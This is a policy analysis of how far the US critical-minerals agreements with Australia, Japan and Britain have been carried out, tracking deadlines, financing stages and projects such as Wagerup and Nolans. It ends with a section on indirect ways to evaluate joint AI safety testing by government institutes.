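An outsider can judge how far an agreement has been carried out by asking whether its promise is specific enough to check, whether a body exists to act on it, whether anyone has committed money, whether anyone has produced anything, and whether the risk it addresses has fallen.

An agreement that passes one of these tests may still fail the next. The US-UK technology deal set a six-month deadline for convening a ministerial working group, but a trade dispute delayed the group. Officials can meet regularly without a budget. If they have one, the refinery they fund may open late, cost too much or fail to reach the purity its customers need. Even a new mine that runs perfectly leaves a magnet maker in Japan as exposed as before if the ore goes to China for refining.

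The order of these questions suits minerals agreements better than AI testing agreements, because two AI institutes can do useful work together with little new money. The questions also don't cover whether the agreement caused any fall in risk. Risk may fall for other reasons, so a sixth check is to consider what would have happened without the agreement.

### Did Australia and the United States meet their deadlines?

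The US-Australia minerals framework of October 2025 gave the governments until 18 April 2026 to hold a ministerial meeting on investment, and until 20 April to be "taking measures to provide" at least US$1 billion in financing.

The ministers met in Tokyo on 14 March, five weeks early. Their communiqué, published in the Australian Government's *Australia and United States advance cooperation* (2026), states that each government had taken measures to provide at least $1 billion, which confirms that the framework meant $1 billion from each. The US Department of Energy's *United States and Australia meet for Mining, Minerals and Metals Investment Ministerial* (2026) reproduces the communiqué, so both governments endorse the claim.

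A lender's encouraging letter to a company arguably counts as a measure under the framework's loose wording, so the governments can say they met the financing deadline. But Australia's Department of Industry had announced that each country would provide the money within six months, and the communiqué does not show that either government had paid out the full amount.

The response group took longer to set up. The Australian Government's text of the framework describes the two countries as already "establishing" it in October 2025, but they did not announce that it had been established until the following March. The framework had put ministers in charge of the group, but the communiqué names "senior representatives" of the two departments. If these representatives are officials, the group has less authority than the framework gave it. The ministers also approved a joint work plan, but the communiqué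 lists only its subjects. They or their delegates are to meet again by 14 March 2027.

### From pipeline to payment

The governments have published several large totals for the framework, and each one counts something different.

| Stage | Record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pipeline of priority projects | $8.5 billion |
| Support announced by March 2026, including letters | $3.6 billion: $1.4 billion from Australia and $2.2 billion from the United States |
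| EXIM letters of interest | More than $2.2 billion for seven projects |
| Signed agreements and equity in projects that companies have decided to build | $100 million and A$200 million of Australian money for Nolans; an estimated $174 million of American equity for Wagerup, plus an Australian stake |
| Money paid out | No published total |
| Minerals produced | None from the two projects under construction |

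The American figure in the communiqué matches Gray's total for the letters of interest EXIM had issued around the time of the signing. The communiqué gives no breakdown, but the match suggests that much of the American support still consisted of letters of interest five months later.

In April, Australia's resources minister, Madeleine King, and trade minister, Don Farrell, announced more than A$5 billion in the Australian Government's *Australia-US Critical Minerals Framework investing in additional projects*. This was probably the same support as the $3.6 billion announced in March, which was worth about A$5.1 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Letters for two projects make up more than a third of A$5 billion: up to A$849 million for a rare earth refinery owned by Tronox and up to A$1 billion for Ardea Resources' nickel and cobalt project near Kalgoorlie. Australian Mining's *Ardea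 taps $1 billion funding for Goongarrie nickel–cobalt JV* describes Ardea's support as conditional and non-binding. But a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Australia and US boost support for critical minerals with $4.5 billion* (2026), stated that the two countries had "committed" the whole amount, nearly double their original pledge.

A letter of support does not commit EXIM to making a loan. In October 2026, its chairman signed one for NioCorp's mine in Nebraska, with a target of lending about 65% of the $1.85 billion construction cost. According to The Vanguard USA's *EXIM signs letter of support for NioCorp's Nebraska mine*, the bank still had to finish checking the application and put it through an internal committee, and its board had not yet authorised the money. The bank can turn down the project at any of these stages.

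EXIM does complete large loans. *Perpetua Secures US$2.9B for Idaho Antimony Project* (Liguid, 2026) reports that the bank's board approved $2.9 billion in May 2026 for a gold and antimony mine in Idaho. That loan exceeds all the support the United States had announced for Australian projects by March. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the Idaho mine will earn money from gold and had already raised more than $850 million from investors. Even so, it shows why a reader should look at the bank's approved loans when judging whether an agreement has been carried out.

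Congress has to renew EXIM's authority by 31 December 2026, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). Without renewal, the bank could not approve new loans, and its letters to Australian companies would be worth little until Congress acted.

### The two projects under construction

The gallium plant at Wagerup is the closest to producing a result that matters for AI hardware. When the framework was signed, Alcoa was aiming for an investment decision and first production, both in 2026 (Alcoa, 2025). Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026) announced the decision on 15 July. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) estimated the American equity at $174 million. Construction began in August, but the Australian Government's *Ground broken on landmark gallium project* gives no date for the first gallium.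 Production in 2026 no longer looks achievable.

Arafura's Nolans rare earth project is larger and slower. The company announced its decision to build on 21 May 2026, in *Final Investment Decision to Deliver Australia's First Fully Integrated Ore-to-Oxide Project* (Arafura Rare Earths, 2026). According to a note in the announcement, the board was "confident" of completing the remaining debt and equity financing. A final investment decision can therefore come before all the financing is in place.

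Work at the site started in October. Chlanda reports in *First sod turned for huge mine near Alice* that, according to King, the Australian government is investing A$1.2 billion of the A$1.6 billion cost. The American share is less clear. King named a US credit agency among the backers, but EXIM's offer of up to $300 million began as a letter of interest, and whether the bank has approved a loan is unconfirmed.

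Australia also helped as a customer. Arafura wanted contracts for 80% of its planned output before building. It reached that level in May, after Australia's strategic reserve and the metals trader Traxys each agreed to buy 500 tonnes a year, according to *Arafura Rare Earths eyes Australia's first ore-to-oxide mine at Nolans*. First production is expected in 2029, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Arafura Approves $1 Billion Nolans Rare Earths Project in Australia*. The Northern Territory government expects the project to be operational late that year, according to the Territory Coordinator's *NT's critical minerals future unlocked as Arafura reaches FID*.

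Several other projects have moved from letters to conditional approvals, in which the lender agrees to the loan in principle but the company must still meet its terms. Two Australian public lenders conditionally approved up to A$180 million for the Donald rare earth project in Victoria, and its owners hope to decide on construction by the end of 2026, according to Energy Fuels' *Donald Rare Earth and Mineral Sands Project Achieves Major Government Financing Milestone* (2026). In August the Pentagon offered a conditional $400 million loan for a scandium mine in New South Wales (The Straits Times' *Pentagon to invest $511 million in Australian rare earth mine* (2026) gives the amount in Singapore dollars).

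Australia is also lending a much larger sum outside the framework. The mining company Iluka expected to have drawn the first A$1.25 billion of a government loan for its rare earth refinery by the end of 2026, according to *Iluka secures $1.2B loan from Australia for rare earths refinery* (2026). The refinery is on neither the March nor the April list of projects, but it is the planned destination for rare earths from two mines on the April list, Goschen and Browns Range. Tracking only the listed projects would therefore miss a refinery that two of them depend on.

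### Has the risk fallen?

New production has not yet reduced the risk, because neither Wagerup nor Nolans has produced anything. How much they could reduce it later depends on how one measures it.

A government worried about a gallium cut-off needs to know whether its own manufacturers could keep working, and China's share of the world market doesn't show that. The Wagerup plant would still leave China with roughly nine-tenths of supply, since Export Finance Australia puts the plant's capacity at 100 tonnes a year, about 10% of global demand. But the plant could cover a good deal of an American shortage of the metal. American companies imported $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, which is less than 100 tonnes at any price above $150 a kilogram. However, Australia and Japan will want some of the output, and the United States also imports gallium inside finished parts.

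Claims about Nolans need the same care. Chlanda reports King's estimate that the mine will supply 4% to 5% of global rare earth demand, but also the Northern Territory chief minister's figure of around 4% of demand outside China for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the main magnet material. These are very different claims, because demand outside China is much smaller than global demand. Industrial Info Resources also gives a global share of about 4%, for 4,440 tonnes of the oxide a year. If the global share is right, Nolans could supply most of the magnet factories now operating outside China, because together they make only about 5% of the world's magnets, though someone would first have to turn the oxide into metal.

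The shortage of capacity in the later stages is likely to last. Homeland Security News Wire's *To Succeed in Rare-Earths Mining, Support the Whole Supply Chain* cites an International Energy Agency finding that, by 2035, existing and announced plants outside the dominant supplier would have refining capacity equal to about two-thirds of expected mine output, while planned magnet production would equal only about a third. The framework's lists partly address this shortage, since about 90% of the support involves processing or refining, according to the law firm Thomsons' *US-Australia critical minerals deal six months in*. However, none of the listed projects appears to be a magnet factory.

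A refinery that relies on Chinese equipment or engineers could open on time and still leave much of the original risk in place, since China already restricts exports of processing technology. Argus' *Australia must stay realistic in metals race* (2026) reports that panellists at a Perth forum said Australia had to be realistic about where it could compete, and called it "a mistake" to shy away from Chinese investment and technology. They may be right about cost.

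### The deadlines for Japan and Britain

Japan and the United States held their ministerial meeting in Tokyo on 14 March, ahead of the 26 April 2026 deadline and on the same day as the Australian one. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. to Cooperate against Critical Mineral Disruptions* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to set up a body of senior officials to prevent supply disruptions and share information. This is probably the "rapid" response group they had promised in October.

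Their financing promise is harder to judge because it doesn't specify an amount. The *Joint Fact Sheet for Japan-U.S. Critical Minerals Project Cooperation* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 13 projects that the governments intend to support, many of them at an early stage. Companies are "exploring" an investment in one case and "considering" development in another. The list includes some committed money, such as a Japanese grant for half of the A$98.5 million feasibility study for Ardea's nickel project, and $5 million from an American agency for a rare earth mine in Brazil. These commitments show that the governments had taken some measures, but they fall well short of a programme on the Australian scale.

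Two of the 13 projects, the Wagerup project and Ardea's, are also on the Australian lists. Each government can fairly claim a part in them, but adding the claims together would count the same 100 tonnes of gallium twice.

Britain's memorandum contains much less that an assessor can check. The UK Government's text called for a ministerial meeting by 3 August 2026, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. The financing clause is so vague that neither government could clearly fail to meet it. According to UK Government (2026) figures from the time of the signing, the critical minerals sector contributed £1.79 billion to the British economy, with more than 50,000 jobs and more than 50 projects. These figures predate any effect of the memorandum, so they are a useful baseline for a later review.

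### What would have happened anyway?

Both Australian projects under construction were well advanced before October 2025. Alcoa's development agreement with a Japanese joint venture for the gallium plant dates from August 2025, two months before the framework (Alcoa, 2025). Arafura Rare Earths announced its debt arrangements in July 2024. Its A$200 million in notes from an Australian public fund originated in a January 2025 term sheet (Australian Mining, 2026).

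Export Finance Australia, a government agency, describes Wagerup as the second project for which government support "enabled" an investment decision "following on from" the framework. The agency is careful to attribute the decision to government support and to say only that the framework came earlier.

The framework does seem to have added the Pentagon's stake in Wagerup and Australia's $100 million in Arafura, which both came with it. A deadline may also have hurried officials along. The strategic reserve's purchases, however, were an Australian policy that the framework only mentions, and Australia lent to Iluka without needing a project list agreed with the United States. The framework probably brought some projects forward, but it is much less likely that Nolans or a gallium plant depended on it.

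Better evidence is possible but takes time. From 2015 to 2019, EXIM could approve few large loans, because its authority lapsed and its board then lacked enough members to vote. The National cites a 2024 Stanford study that found global sales of American companies relying on the bank fell by 18% over those years. Estimating such an effect requires data on many companies over several years, but the Australian framework has about a dozen named projects and little more than a year of history. For now, the most practical test would be to compare what lenders had offered each company in September 2025 with what it eventually got.

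### Gray's comparison of the American minerals agreements

Gray's August 2026 working paper, the broadest assessment of these agreements so far, compares their terms, the money attached to them and their timetables, drawing mainly on official texts, government fact sheets and published analysis. It sorts the agreements into four tiers by how developed their institutions are and how ready they are to operate.

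| Tier | Partners | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia, Japan | Response groups and dated promises |
| 2 | Thailand, Malaysia, South Korea, Vietnam, Britain, the Philippines | Some working content, often training or investment |
| 3 | Argentina, Cook Islands, Ecuador, Guinea, Morocco, Paraguay, Peru, United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan | Early-stage memorandums without specific finance |
| 4 | Ukraine, Democratic Republic of Congo | One-off agreements that also deal with war or peace |

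Gray's main finding is that public finance so far covers an estimated single-digit percentage of the investment needed to meaningfully reduce dependence on China. Because new mines open slowly, Gray does not expect a measurable effect before the 2030s. For Western countries to supply 30% to 40% of their own needs by 2040, governments would have to raise about ten times as much money as they have pledged and keep their policies steady through several changes of administration.

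The direction of this finding is convincing, but the percentage is uncertain. The paper's summary gives a single-digit share, a later passage says "low single-digit", and the conclusion says "perhaps 10 per cent". The main text gives no dollar figure for the total need, so readers cannot check the calculation. If $20 billion of projects were 5% of the total need, for instance, the total would be $400 billion. Wagerup, which needs no new mine, could also beat the timetable.

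The classification also has faults. Gray counts eighteen agreements, but the tables list nineteen partners. The text places all eleven agreements from the February 2026 ministerial meeting in the third tier, while the tables put two of them, with Britain and the Philippines, in the second. The agreement with Congo is listed as signed in one place and as still under negotiation in another. The numbering misleadingly suggests that the fourth tier ranks lowest, when it is a separate category containing two binding agreements, one of which created an investment fund.

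A larger weakness is that the paper measures what governments wrote better than what they did. Gray names the April financing deadline and the July report on mineral tariffs as tests of whether the agreements are working, but does not report the outcome of either. The paper appeared five months after the Tokyo meeting and gives the American stake in Wagerup as unspecified, although the Pentagon had by then announced an estimate.

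Other assessments have a similar gap. SAFE's comparison records whether each deal is binding, names projects, includes an investment commitment, or covers prices and asset sales, but it has no column for money paid or minerals produced. Thomsons, which writes for investors, is more enthusiastic and describes the Australian framework as a new model of government involvement that makes Australia a preferred partner. That reasonably describes the announcements, but six months in, no listed company had yet decided to build.

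In the Federation of American Scientists' *International Collabs Strengthen Domestic Critical Minerals Efforts* (2026), Aleksandra Srdanovic calls the technology deals "effectively toothless" because they bind nobody and commit no money. Srdanovic wants Congress to create a funded minerals partnership programme at the State Department, led by a Senate-confirmed director. That would help settle who acts and who pays. But two projects under the Australian framework have reached construction even though it is not binding either. Legal force matters less when public lenders already have money and companies already have plans, which is rarely true of a new research programme.

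### Who checks the governments' claims

The American minerals agreements with Australia and Britain each contain a clause on "post-project analysis". The clause leaves the governments to decide later what the analysis will contain, and it sets no date for a report and provides for no outside reviewer. It could become useful if the governments settled what to measure before the first plants opened, because afterwards they could choose the measures that look best.

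No national audit office or parliamentary committee seems to have reviewed the Australian, Japanese or British minerals texts. Audit offices are well placed to do so because they can usually read the confidential files of public lenders, so they could find out how many letters had become loans and why others had failed. The nearest thing to an official review at present is the decision on renewing EXIM, but Congress is judging the whole bank. Mining made up about 40% of EXIM's exposure in the 2026 financial year, and the rest included gas exports. Critics argue that the bank distorts private markets and puts taxpayers' money at risk, and those arguments would apply even if every Australian project succeeded.

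Governments could make outside checks much easier by publishing one table, updated twice a year, that lists the money offered, approved and paid for each project and the tonnes sold. The table would not need to include prices or contract terms, some of which companies would object to publishing. It would be more awkward for ministers, who could no longer announce previously promised money as new.

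### Judging AI safety work that stays secret

Quantities of gallium are easier to measure than the results of joint AI tests. The most important result of a test may be a dangerous flaw that the developer quietly fixes, and publishing the details could help an attacker. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What is public so far | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reports | American and British reports on two models in 2024 and one in 2026 | The institutes may leave out their most serious findings |
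| Changes by developers | Anthropic's account of weaknesses that government testers found | The developer chooses what to disclose, and its own staff might have found the same flaws |
| Shared methods | The American institute runs many tests on British software | Two teams can use the same software and still test differently |
| Staff exchanged | Promises, but no numbers | A visit may involve no access to unreleased models |

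A count of flaws found and fixed would help, but it is ambiguous by itself. A drop from ten flaws one year to two the next could mean that models had become safer or that testers had less time. A developer could reduce the ambiguity by planting known weaknesses in a test version of its model without telling the institutes where they were. If two institutes found eight out of ten when working together, but each found five when working alone, that would be good evidence that working together was worthwhile. They could publish those numbers without describing any weakness in a real product.

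To check whether sharing test methods has worked, both institutes could run the same private tasks on the same model every year and publish only the gap between their scores. In 2024 their results on cyber attacks pointed in opposite directions, though they used different tasks. If the gap shrank over several years, that would show that the cooperation had improved measurement. For staff exchanges, the number of visitors, how long they stayed and the kinds of model they could examine would be enough to distinguish real secondments from study tours.

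Answering some questions requires a security clearance. Britain allows a parliamentary committee to read classified material on its intelligence agencies, and a similar arrangement could cover joint AI tests. Without giving technical details, the reviewers could report whether the institutes had found serious problems, told the developer in time and followed up. This would require the institutes to cooperate with Parliament, which the British institute was slow to do in 2026.

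It is sometimes possible to tell what would have happened without the cooperation. The British institute had already planned its own, later test of Kimi K3, so working with the Americans led to an earlier test and added the second institute's data, but it was not the reason a test took place. Institutes could make this comparison possible more often by recording, before each joint project, what each of them would do alone.

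The hardest question to answer from this evidence is whether the risk from AI has fallen. A test that finds a flaw reduces the danger only if the developer fixes the flaw and the fix holds, and a new model may have the same flaw a few months later. The planted weaknesses and repeated tasks would measure how well the institutes work together, but not how many attacks or accidents that work had prevented.
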